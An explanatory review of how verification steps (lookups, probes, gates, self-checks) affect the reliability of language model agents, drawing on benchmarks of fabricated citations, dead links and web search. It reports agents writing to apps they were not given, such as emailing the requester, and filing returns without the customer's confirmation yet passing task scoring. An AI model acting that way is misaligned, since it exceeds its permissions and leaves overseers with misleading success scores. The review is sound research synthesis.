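# Checking Before Writing: Verification Steps and the Reliability of Language Model Agents

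## What counts as checking first, and how is its effect measured?

A language model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, calling software tools and using their results to decide what to do next. Companies use agents to answer questions, fix code, book travel and deal with customers. Agents make two broad kinds of mistake. They make claims that no source supports, and they take actions that nobody wanted, such as refunding the wrong order. A common remedy is to have the agent check something first, for instance by looking up the fact or reading the customer's record before changing it. How much this helps depends heavily on the check, particularly on whether it gives the model information it did not already have.

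### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent runs the model in a loop. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists an agent's parts as a model, a set of tools and written instructions. The loop runs until the model gives a final answer, an error occurs, or the program reaches a limit on the number of turns.

The best-known form of the loop comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose name joins "reasoning" and "acting". At each step the model writes a thought and then an action, usually a tool call. The software carries out the action and returns a result, called the observation. All three go into the context, the running text the model reads before writing the next step.

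*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders, where a second language model plays the customer. A customer might ask to return a water bottle for a refund. A careful agent first calls a tool that finds accounts by name and postal code. It then reads the order, which shows that the bottle cost $54.04 and has arrived. It lists the details, waits for the customer to say yes, and calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and the credit card for the refund. The loop doesn't enforce this order, so the agent could call the return tool in its first step and guess the item number.

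In ReAct's terms, a thought works only with what is already in the context and has no effect outside the model, while a tool call can return new information. The original experiments were an early hint of how much this matters. Yao and colleagues let PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, search Wikipedia, and compared it with the same model reasoning without tools. In a sample of failures they sorted by hand, invented facts or reasoning made up 56% of the failures without tools and none of those with them. ReAct was more accurate at verifying claims (60.9% against 56.3%) but less accurate on questions that needed several Wikipedia passages (27.4% against 29.4%), partly because some searches returned nothing useful.

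The evidence that ReAct improves planning is weaker. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the gains in a text-based household game to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task. In newer experiments, ReAct mostly serves as the baseline without a check. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way, as an agent that executes every action immediately. Such an agent may still read records when the model chooses to.

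Retrieval-augmented generation is a simpler way to supply outside information. Lewis et al. (2020) introduced it in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. A search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes ordinary generation as a function from an input x to an output y, and retrieval as a way to enrich x. In the simplest version, the system searches once for every question. An agent with a search tool has to decide whether to search, and can search again if the first result is poor.

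Each tool performs either a read action, which returns information and changes nothing, like fetching the order, or a write action, which changes something, like filing the return. Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) observe in *ACCORD* that writes are typically irreversible and largely determine whether a task succeeds. Software can often tell reads from writes without a model. In one of the paper's test environments, for example, web requests that create, replace or delete something count as writes. Labels supplied by a tool's maker are less reliable. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets the maker mark a tool as read-only, but the mark is only a hint, and a tool that carries it may still delete files.

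### Four kinds of check

Suppose the customer asks whether the shop accepts returns of used bottles. An agent that searches the returns policy before it answers is doing a **lookup**, which means searching documents, a database or the web for facts.

A **probe** is narrower. It is a read action that tests whether a particular write the agent has in mind is correct. Before refunding $54.04 to a certain card, for example, the agent might check whether the card belongs to the customer and whether the order has arrived. The value of a probe depends on the question it is meant to answer. Oh and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. It confirms the amount and the guest list but misses a message in which one guest cancelled.

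A **gate** is a rule, enforced by software outside the model, that blocks an output or action until some condition holds. In the simulated shop, the tool returns an error if the agent names a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) describes a broader gate, which intercepts every write and returns a request to verify until the agent has logged a successful verification. The condition can also be a person's approval, which OpenAI recommends for large refunds.

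In a **self-check**, the model reviews its own answer or plan without new outside information. For example, it might reread the draft refund and check whether the amount looks right. This can work when the model overlooked a line of an order record already in its context. If the model never fetched the record, rereading cannot supply it, so self-checks have performed worse than checks against outside data.

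These categories overlap in practice. Lookups, probes and self-checks differ in where their information comes from, while a gate determines whether the agent can skip the check, so a gate can require a probe. Under the shop's written policy, the agent must get an explicit yes before any return, but no tool enforces this rule, so the agent can ignore it.

### Before drafting, or before release

"Checking first" can mean gathering facts before drafting anything, such as searching before answering, or drafting an answer or action and checking it before releasing it. Many of the strongest experiments are of the second kind. Jiang and colleagues pause the agent each time it proposes a write and hand the proposal to a separate model, which can take read actions before approving or rejecting it. Oh and colleagues also start from a drafted write. Such experiments support checking before an action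 takes effect, but they provide much less evidence on whether an agent should research a task before forming a plan.

Waiting for a draft is useful because the draft shows what needs checking. An agent that explores the shop's database in advance cannot predict which facts will matter. But a model that has already written a draft may look for reasons to keep it. Oh and colleagues try to limit this by having the model write down specific ways the action could be wrong before it looks at new evidence.

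*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) directly compares methods that cite sources while writing with methods that add or check citations after a draft, mostly using one small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Human raters found citations that were invented, or that pointed outside the reference collection, in 41% of outputs from the first group and 37% from the second. The gap is small, and the methods differ in more than their timing. Access to retrieved documents made a far bigger difference, raising the citation score of the cite-while-writing approach from 27% to 77% on a fact-verification dataset.

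A third option is to check after release, but this is a weaker safeguard for actions. Althoubi (2026) points out in *Look Before You Leap* that later repair usually starts with an error message, and some wrong shell commands and file edits don't produce one.

### What the experiments count

A fabrication is output that the agent presents as fact but that has no basis in any source, record or tool result. Citations can fail in two ways. In a reference failure, the cited source does not exist or the citation misidentifies it. In a support failure, the source is real but does not contain what the agent attributes to it. Checking only that a source exists will catch reference failures but miss support failures.

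The basic measure is the share of claims that are false, but the share of answers containing a false claim can be much higher. If 2% of claims are false, errors are independent, and each answer contains 20 claims, about a third of answers contain at least one false claim. Saxena and colleagues use the stricter measure, in which an answer fails if any claim in it lacks support. Abstention, meaning that the agent declines to answer because it has too little information, also affects the count. A model that declines half the questions can halve its number of false answers without getting any better at answering questions correctly.

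Harm is harder to count, so experiments mostly count wrong writes, such as a refund to the wrong card, or unauthorized writes, such as a correct refund that the customer never confirmed. Task success, the most common measure, can miss unauthorized writes. In the simulated shop, an agent succeeds if the final database matches the intended one and its messages contain the required information. Yao and colleagues note that an agent can pass after filing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

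*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports that, in one set of runs across 16 models, agents wrote to an app they had not been given in 23.9% of runs, most often to email or text the person who had asked for the work. The task's own scoring failed 83.7% of those runs and passed the rest, so a passing score does not rule out such a write.

Reads are scored more leniently than writes. *Gaia2* (2026) leaves reads out of its scoring because many different sequences of reads can lead to the correct writes. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) allows many extra lookups but penalizes the first unjustified change to a shopping cart. This is sensible for judging harm, but it leaves out the time and money that checking takes. Those need separate measures, as do false refusals, which are correct outputs or actions that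 a check blocks.

### The same model, with and without

Comparing logged results from agents that checked with results from agents that did not can make checking look worse or better than it is. If an agent reads more records when a request looks odd, and odd requests go wrong more often, checking will appear to do harm. If stronger models happen to check more, better results that come from their strength will be attributed to checking.

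Harder software bugs take coding agents more steps and also defeat more of them, so failed runs can be longer even if extra steps are not themselves a sign of trouble. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reported that failed runs are longer than successful ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found the same for all 19 agents, over 9,374 runs on a shared set of 500 bugs. But when they compared agents on the same bug, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs.

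Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that agents which spent a larger share of their steps on tests and other validation solved more bugs, with a correlation of 0.50. This suggests that validation helps, but the agents ran on different models, which could also explain the difference. One agent solved 78% of the bugs while spending 0.1% of its steps on validation.

A fair comparison keeps the model and tasks the same and changes only the check. It also needs repeated runs, because an agent's results vary between attempts. In the simulated shop, GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, solved about 61% of tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving the same task on all eight of eight attempts was below 25%. A check also usually gives the model extra time to reconsider, which might help by itself. Jiang and colleagues therefore include a useful baseline, an agent that revises each proposed write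 without probing anything.

### How many errors remain

A check does two things to a stream of proposed actions: it stops some of the wrong ones and some of the right ones. Let p be the share of proposals that are wrong, r the catch rate (the share of wrong proposals that the check stops) and f the false-refusal rate (the share of right proposals that it stops). Wrong actions that get through make up p(1 − r) of all proposals, and right actions that get through make up (1 − p)(1 − f). The share of released actions that are wrong is therefore

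p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 refunds, of which 100 are wrong. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Wrong, released | Right, released | Right, refused | Wrong share of released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 900 | 0 | 10% |
| r = 0.9, f = 0.05 | 10 | 855 | 45 | 1.2% |
| r = 0.2, f = 0.02 | 80 | 882 | 18 | 8.3% |

The second check makes few false refusals, but it lets most of the wrong refunds through. A check with r equal to f does not separate wrong refunds from correct ones. If it stopped half of all refunds at random, 50 wrong refunds would go out instead of 100, but they would still be 10% of those released.

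The share of refusals that are mistaken also depends on the base rate p. With the stronger check above, 45 of the 135 refusals are mistaken, or one in three. If only 10 of the 1,000 proposals were wrong, the same check would stop 9 of them along with about 50 good ones, and roughly five refusals in six would be mistaken. Test sets often contain far more errors than ordinary work does. Althoubi, who measures both r and f, uses four invalid shell commands for every valid one, so the share of justified refusals in that test would not carry over to an agent that usually gets its commands right.

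The formula describes a single pass, but many agents try again after a refusal. If the new drafts were no better than the old ones, repeated attempts would eventually produce a refund for all 1,000 customers, and about 12 of them, the same 1.2%, would be wrong. In practice, a probe can return the fact the agent lacked, which should improve the next draft. The formula also covers only actions that the agent proposes. If a customer asks for two refunds and the agent omits the second, a check on proposed writes won't catch the omission.

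## Does searching for facts before answering reduce fabrication?

Web search substantially reduces fabrication, but it leaves many errors in long, detailed answers. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading models of late 2025 on difficult questions, with and without a search tool. Search cut the average failure rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and from 53.8% to 38.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking. With search, the models rarely invented sources, but they still often cited real ones for claims those sources do not support.

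### How HalluHard works

The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier collection for testing legal AI tools. A language model wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers that appeared no later than 2023. Half of those papers had more than 1,000 citations and half had between 5 and 30, so many of the questions concern work that few other texts discuss. One research question asks how survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for studying the time until an event, handles incomplete observations. The medical questions draw on official guidelines, and the coding questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir. Domain experts reviewed all the questions.

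Each conversation has three turns. The model answers the opening question and then two follow-up questions, which a second language model writes after reading the conversation so far. Every question includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim where the claim appears.

A judge, also built on a language model, then checks the answers. It picks out claims that carry a citation and searches for the cited source, refining its query for up to five rounds. It downloads web pages and PDFs, selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text, and compares the claim with that text. A claim passes the reference test only if the source exists and every detail of the citation is right, including the year. It passes the content test only if the source supports the whole claim. Fan and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination if it fails either test. Statements that the model could not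 verify something don't count as hallucinations.

Coding answers rarely cite sources, so the judge reads the whole response and fails it if any installation command, import or function call refers to something that does not exist. The coding figures are therefore shares of responses, while the figures for the other three fields are shares of claims.

To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labelling just over 120 claims from ten research answers. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of verdicts about whether a cited source exists and 92.5% of verdicts about whether it supports the claim. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% and 87.9% of these verdicts, respectively. SAFE, an older method that uses only search-engine snippets, matched it on 81.8% of the verdicts about support. The sample was small and came from one field, so the exact rates are uncertain by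 at least a few points. The differences between search and no search are more reliable because the same judge scored both.

### Results by field

The table gives failure rates in percent.

| Field | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
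| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

The startling rates without search measure how often a reader who followed a citation would find a problem with it. They don't mean that most of what the models wrote was false, because a true statement fails if the model attributes it to the wrong paper or gets the year of a court case wrong. Without search, the models had to produce exact citations from memory, often for obscure material.

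Search helped most with research papers and medical guidelines, where the models did worst from memory. On medical questions, search cut Opus's failure rate from six claims in seven to less than one in three.

Failure rates were higher with search in two cases. Opus's rate on coding rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, and GPT-5.2-thinking's rate on law rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. Both differences are small enough to be chance, given 600 coding responses and at most 1,500 legal claims per model, so it is safer to conclude that search made no measurable difference there than that it did harm. Search did help the other model in each field. GPT-5.2-thinking's coding failures fell by half, and Opus's legal failures fell by about a quarter. Most of Opus's increase on coding came from Elixir, where its failure rate rose from 23.3% to 32.0%. Its rate rose by two points in Python and did not change in R.

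These results may depend on how each model uses its search tool. Fan and colleagues left the tools at their default settings, which let the model decide when to search. The experiment therefore measures the effect of having search available. A rule that required a search for every claim might do better.

Adding search to GPT-5.2-thinking lowered its average failure rate by 15.6 points, more than the 11.0-point drop from upgrading GPT-5-thinking to GPT-5.2-thinking without search. More reasoning effort did not reliably help. The search comparison covers only two models because the judge could not open the links that Google's search tool returned for Gemini, and the open-weight models had no built-in search.

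### Real sources, unsupported claims

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report reference failures and support failures separately. The two overlap, because a claim that cites a nonexistent paper almost always also fails the content test. Subtracting the reference failure rate from the total failure rate gives the share of claims that cite a real, correctly identified source that does not support them. The last column of this table shows this share, again as a percentage of all claims.

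| | Reference failures | Support failures | Correct source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 46.2 |

Opus and GPT-5.2-thinking both got nearly all their references right once they could search. Search also halved the share of Opus's claims that misreported a real source, but for GPT-5.2-thinking that share only fell from 47.2% to 46.2%.

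Search did lower GPT-5.2-thinking's rate of misreporting. Of its claims with a correct reference, about 66% lacked support without search and 49% with it. For Opus, the share fell from about 74% to 24%. But search also gave GPT-5.2-thinking many more correct references, so its answers contained about as many misreported sources as they did without search. These errors are harder to spot than invented papers because the citation leads to a real document on the right subject.

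Models find a source more easily than they report what it says, and Fan and colleagues suggest that the main reason is how often each kind of information appears online. Other papers, indexes and web pages repeat a paper's title, while its detailed findings may appear only in the full text. They see a similar pattern in code, where models more often misuse a function than import a package that does not exist.

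The models also could not open PDF files from the links they retrieved, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model that cannot read the full text can confirm that a paper exists and perhaps read a summary, then fill in the details from memory or by guessing.

The content test is also harder to pass. A citation points to one record, which the model can copy from a search result, but a claim may have several parts and fails if the source doesn't support all of them. In one example, a model gave a correct citation for the paper behind SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time.

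Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT more often retrieved research papers, which may explain much of the gap between the two models. If so, part of Opus's advantage came from using pages that are easier to open and summarize, and it might shrink on questions that only a research paper can answer.

Retrieval works much better when the model can copy the answer. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models on assigning codes from SNOMED, a standard catalogue of clinical concepts, to terms in medical text. Without retrieval, between 10.9% and 19.3% of the codes did not exist, depending on the model and the set-up. With retrieval, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet each invented one code. A model can still choose a real code for the wrong concept, just as it can cite a real paper for a claim that isn't in it.

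### Why errors carry over into later turns

On legal, research and medical questions, failure rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the context, which includes the model's own earlier answers. If the model invented a paper in its first answer, that paper stays in the context with nothing to mark it as false.

Among models without search, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references (about 20%) later in the research conversations, GPT-5.2-thinking repeated 19 of 152, and Opus repeated 10 of 256. Direct repetition probably explains only part of the rise. These counts miss cases where a model builds on an earlier mistake without citing it again. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, because the model that wrote them had instructions to be specific.

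In the coding conversations, the failure rate fell over the three turns, which suggests that the difficulty of the questions matters. Fan and colleagues found that these conversations usually began with a broad request to build something and then narrowed to fixing one function, which left less room for fabrication.

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) provides separate evidence that a citation in the context can influence what a model writes next. Its experiments added citations to prompts for seven models, and on average both real and invented citations raised the hallucination rate compared with no citation. In some conditions, however, invented citations lowered the rate by 6.5 points for Claude and 13.9 for Llama, possibly because they made the models less likely to accept the claim. This supports the carry-over explanation only indirectly, because the citations came from the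 experimenters and not from the model's own earlier answers.

If the explanation is right, a lookup is more useful early in a conversation than late. A search in the third turn may return good sources for the new question but leave the invented paper from the first turn in the conversation.

### Figures for newer models

Newer models have replaced both of those in the HalluHard comparison, and matched results for the replacements are hard to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged an error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged error. The test compares two models and does not isolate the effect of browsing. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations will be much higher than in ordinary use, because the conversations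 are unusually error-prone.

The same document describes a test in which the model receives a task that would normally need a search, but the search tool is unavailable. An answer fails if it does not mention that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. This improvement is useful because a user who knows that no search took place can treat the answer with more caution.

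*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside digest of Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos Preview, describes three factual tests, all run without web search or other tools. On a set of difficult questions written by people, Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. The older Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly. These results measure how much a model knows from memory, but showing whether search reduces fabrication would also require results with search.

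The clearest pair of figures from a laboratory is older. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers tests of long answers about well-documented subjects, in which a grader checks individual facts. Two charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, give these rates for GPT-5-thinking:

| Test | Browsing off | Browsing on |
|---|---|---|
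| LongFact-Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact-Objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% |

The rates are far lower than on HalluHard, but browsing again reduced errors. It removed between about a third and three quarters of them, compared with about half for Opus and 29% for GPT-5.2-thinking on HalluHard. OpenAI later gave figures for GPT-5.2. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that relays them from a news report, lists an average hallucination rate of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and a lower rate with browsing.

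Google's FACTS benchmark also tests models with and without search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that on questions models had to answer from memory, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 30.6%. On questions where they could search, the scores were 83.8%, 77.7% and 73.2%. Because the two sets of questions differ, each model's gain doesn't measure the effect of search. But the gap between the best and worst of the three shrank from 46 points to 11, which would make sense if search helps most when a model recalls little.

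### What models do without a lookup

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures factual recall, so it provides a baseline that looking facts up has to improve on. An agent writes the questions from reliable sources, and people then review them. The subjects include business, health, law, science and software engineering.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025, it argued that most tests encourage guessing because they don't penalize wrong answers. AA-Omniscience subtracts points for wrong answers and gives zero for declining to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. At launch, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

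By November 2026 the best models scored well above zero, even though Artificial Analysis had made the test harder by removing questions that models answered too easily. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Models scored almost the same on the public and private questions, so memorized test questions probably don't explain the high scores.

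The benchmark also has a hallucination rate, with an unusual definition:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it does not answer correctly, so a model can do well on it while knowing little. For example, a model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 2 wrong and declines the other 48 has a hallucination rate of 2 out of 50, or 4%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in the test, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

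Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. If its net score of 46 is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two thirds of those it did not get right. So the most accurate model was also fairly likely to guess when it lacked the answer. This could matter for agents that decide when to search, since a model that doesn't detect a gap in its knowledge is less likely to search.

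### Why rates from different tests don't compare

Without search, GPT-5-thinking had a hallucination rate of 64.8% on HalluHard and 1.1% on LongFact-Concepts. Both figures may be accurate, because HalluHard asks for exact citations on specialized subjects, while LongFact asks about subjects that many web pages cover. The tests also count different things.

HalluHard counts an unsupported claim as a hallucination. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which a claim must contradict the reference answer, contradict itself or get a specific detail wrong. Adding information that isn't in the reference answer does not count by itself. The same response could therefore be labeled a hallucination on HalluHard but not under the narrower definition.

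Tests also differ in whether they count claims or whole answers. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) reports both rates. It then recalculates each, counting only claims that the reference answer contradicts, which gives four hallucination rates for the same set of answers.

How large an improvement looks can depend on whether errors are measured by claim or by response. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares models on real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5-thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong, and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. The figures for the older o3 model were 12.7% and 22.0%. Its error rate was almost three times as high by claim and more than four times as high by response.

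The measured fabrication rate can also depend on whether repeated items are counted once or every time. In the SNOMED tests, counting repeats, 19.3% of the codes Claude Sonnet produced did not exist, compared with 52.5% of its distinct codes.

For these reasons, a rate of 30% on one test and 5% on another cannot show which model or method is better.

Search also makes short-answer tests too easy. The questions in SimpleQA each have a single undisputed answer. Fan and colleagues note that a version of GPT-4o with search reached 90% on the test, and GPT-5-thinking with search reached 95.1%. About 3% of the test's answers are probably wrong, so a perfect model would score around 97%, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress.

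SimpleQA saturates when models can search because a search engine often returns the name or date directly, and the model only has to copy it. Search helps most with finding information, which is most of what a short answer requires. A detailed answer also requires the model to read its sources and report them accurately, so a model that scores 95% on SimpleQA with search may still misreport many of the papers it cites in a long answer.

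HalluHard has the opposite bias. Its designers chose obscure material to keep the test difficult, so its failure rates are probably higher than those for everyday questions. The ChatGPT figures also suggest this, since even o3 got only 12.7% of its claims wrong with browsing.

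## Do existence checks remove invented citations and software packages?

An existence check, the narrowest kind of lookup, queries a database or server to find out whether a named paper, web page or software package exists. In the best experiments, such checks cut dead links to a few percent or less and invented package names to zero. But they don't show whether an existing item is the one the model should have named, and badly built checks reject a lot of correct output.

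### How often models invent references

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science. The share of invalid references ranged from 14.23% for a DeepSeek model to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. A program searched for each title in academic indexes and then on the wider web, and flagged the reference as invalid if no title it found was more than 90% similar. The team checked 400 of the flagged references by hand and confirmed that 392 were invalid.

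The prompt partly explains the high rates. It demanded exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and forbade an empty list, so a model that could list only four suitable papers had to invent the rest or break the instructions. Xu and colleagues therefore treat their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate for ordinary use. The share of invalid references also varied by subject, averaging 28.8% in computational linguistics and 80.2% in digital libraries. It varied even more by date, from 27.6% of references dated 2000 to 98.75% of those dated 2025, a year that the models' training data barely covered.

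*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) found a lower range of rates for invented citations across ten models and 69,557 citations, from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Every model had a higher rate when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" work than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" work, by an average of 19 percentage points. Structural engineering had the highest rate of the four fields (50.1%) and AI the lowest (26.6%). None of the models produced references when the prompts did not ask for them.

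Naser's rates depend heavily on how strictly the check matches citations to records. Each citation received a score from 0 to 100, based mostly on the title and partly on the authors and year, and only citations that scored 80 or more counted as real. Lowering the threshold to 65 changes the range to 9.3% to 23.8% and reduces the overall rate from about 42% to 17%. The lower threshold is probably more accurate, because when Naser used a separate model with web search to check 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79, it classified 71 as real. So more than half of the "hallucinated" citations were probably real papers with garbled details. An agent that used the strict threshold would discard these citations, which only needed correcting.

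Newer models still invent references when they work from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4% without web search. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabricated and only 31.8% were correct in every detail. A common error was to name the right first author and make up the others.

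### Does turning on search help?

Xu and colleagues also ran their test with online search and step-by-step reasoning switched on, and the average share of invalid references rose slightly, from 52.65% to 54.78%. For nine of the 13 models, the share changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's share rose from 42.54% to 58.97%, while that of Baidu's ERNIE fell from 75.77% to 68.12%.

This is weak evidence against search. The team reached all the models through a third-party service, whose settings may not have activated each company's own search tool. The team also asked for references "based on your knowledge", which doesn't encourage a model to search. Many of the differences are so small that some models may never have searched. In HalluHard, which used the companies' own search tools, search removed most reference failures.

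### Links to pages that never existed

Models with working search tools still invent some web addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten search-enabled systems gave in their answers to 100 research questions. When a link was dead, they checked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages. They counted the link as stale if the archive held a copy, since the page had once existed, and as hallucinated otherwise.

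By this measure, between 3.0% and 13.3% of links were hallucinated. These figures are approximate. The archive is incomplete, so the count includes some real pages that have since disappeared. It may also miss a few invented links, because the team did not count links as dead when a site refused automated visits.

Deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary search-enabled models. But there were only two such agents, and Google's, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied almost three quarters of the group's links. It hallucinated 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's agent hallucinated 3.5%, which is below the average for the ordinary models. The gap therefore reflects Google's agent more than deep research in general.

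A model that searches can still invent a plausible address, because it writes the address as ordinary text unless the software makes it copy a link from the search results. Four of OpenAI's search-enabled models had no stale links, so every dead link they gave was to a page with no archived copy. Rao and colleagues read this as a sign that the models did not take those addresses from search results. They suggest that OpenAI's deep research agent may do better because it cites only pages it has visited, though they could not confirm this from outside.

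### What a link checker achieves

Rao and colleagues built a small tool, urlhealth, that an agent can call on its own citations. It works as follows:

1. The tool requests the page from the server.
2. If the server returns the page normally, the tool marks the link as live.
3. If the server reports that the page does not exist, the tool looks for a copy in the Wayback Machine. It marks the link as dead if there is a copy and as probably hallucinated if there is none.
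4. If the server gives any other response, or none, the tool marks the link as unknown.

The agent can then replace a bad link and test the new one. The experiment used 435 expert-written questions. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could call the tool while searching and writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to finish a draft before checking it in a separate turn, because Google's interface did not allow both tools at once. All three improved, so the tool seems to work either way, but the experiment does not show which timing is better.

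Rao and colleagues report two sets of results that seem to conflict. For GPT-5.1, they report that 0.6% of the links in final answers were dead, but elsewhere they list 1.8% of its links as probably hallucinated. The 1.8% is a share of all the links the model proposed, which would include links it tested and then dropped, so the 0.6% is the better guide to what a reader would see. This explanation fits Claude less well, since its rate is higher for final answers (0.8%) than for all proposed links (0.5%, counting both dead and probably hallucinated ones). For GPT-5.1, the choice of figure makes little difference to the conclusion, because adding stale links to the 1.8% gives 2.4%, which is still far below its rate without the tool.

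The table uses the figures for final answers, except in the last column, which covers all proposed links. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Dead links, no tool | Dead links, with tool | Unknown, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0 | 0.6 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1 | 0.1 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 20.2 |

The unknown links matter because there are so many. Most belong to publishers and other sites that block automated visitors. Rao and colleagues used a real browser to open 600 unknown links from answers written without the tool, and 11% were dead. If the rate is the same for unknown links in the checked answers, the true share of dead links after checking is roughly 1.5% to 3%. The figures without the tool would also rise, so the improvement is real but smaller than it appears in the table, especially for Claude.

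Some of the improvement may also come from citing less. GPT-5.1 gave 11.1 links per question with the tool, compared with 46.4 across the full set of questions without it. The counts are not fully comparable, because the larger one comes from the list of sources the model's search tool returned.

A model also has to act on what the tool reports. In an early trial, the smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 48 hallucinated links remained, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were not live. A program that deleted every flagged link would not have this problem.

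### Correcting a reference that exists

A live link can still lead to a page that does not support the claim, as many of the citations in HalluHard did. A reference to a real paper can also have the wrong authors, year or page numbers. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, measured such errors in BibTeX entries, the structured records that many researchers use to build reference lists. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and author names for 931 real papers, with search switched on. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of entries had every field correct. Accuracy was 27.7 points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, which suggests that the models still relied on memory.

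Checking that each paper exists would have missed many of these errors. Rao and Callison-Burch instead had the model draft each entry, then revise it to match the official record, which a program fetched. The share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%. Giving the model the same program as a tool while it wrote the entry helped less on this task and introduced more new errors, with a regression rate of 4.8% against 0.8% for the separate revision step.

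### Invented software packages

Programmers usually install packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published, by name from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If a model invents a package name, the installation normally fails with an error. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can find out which names models tend to invent and publish malware under them. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

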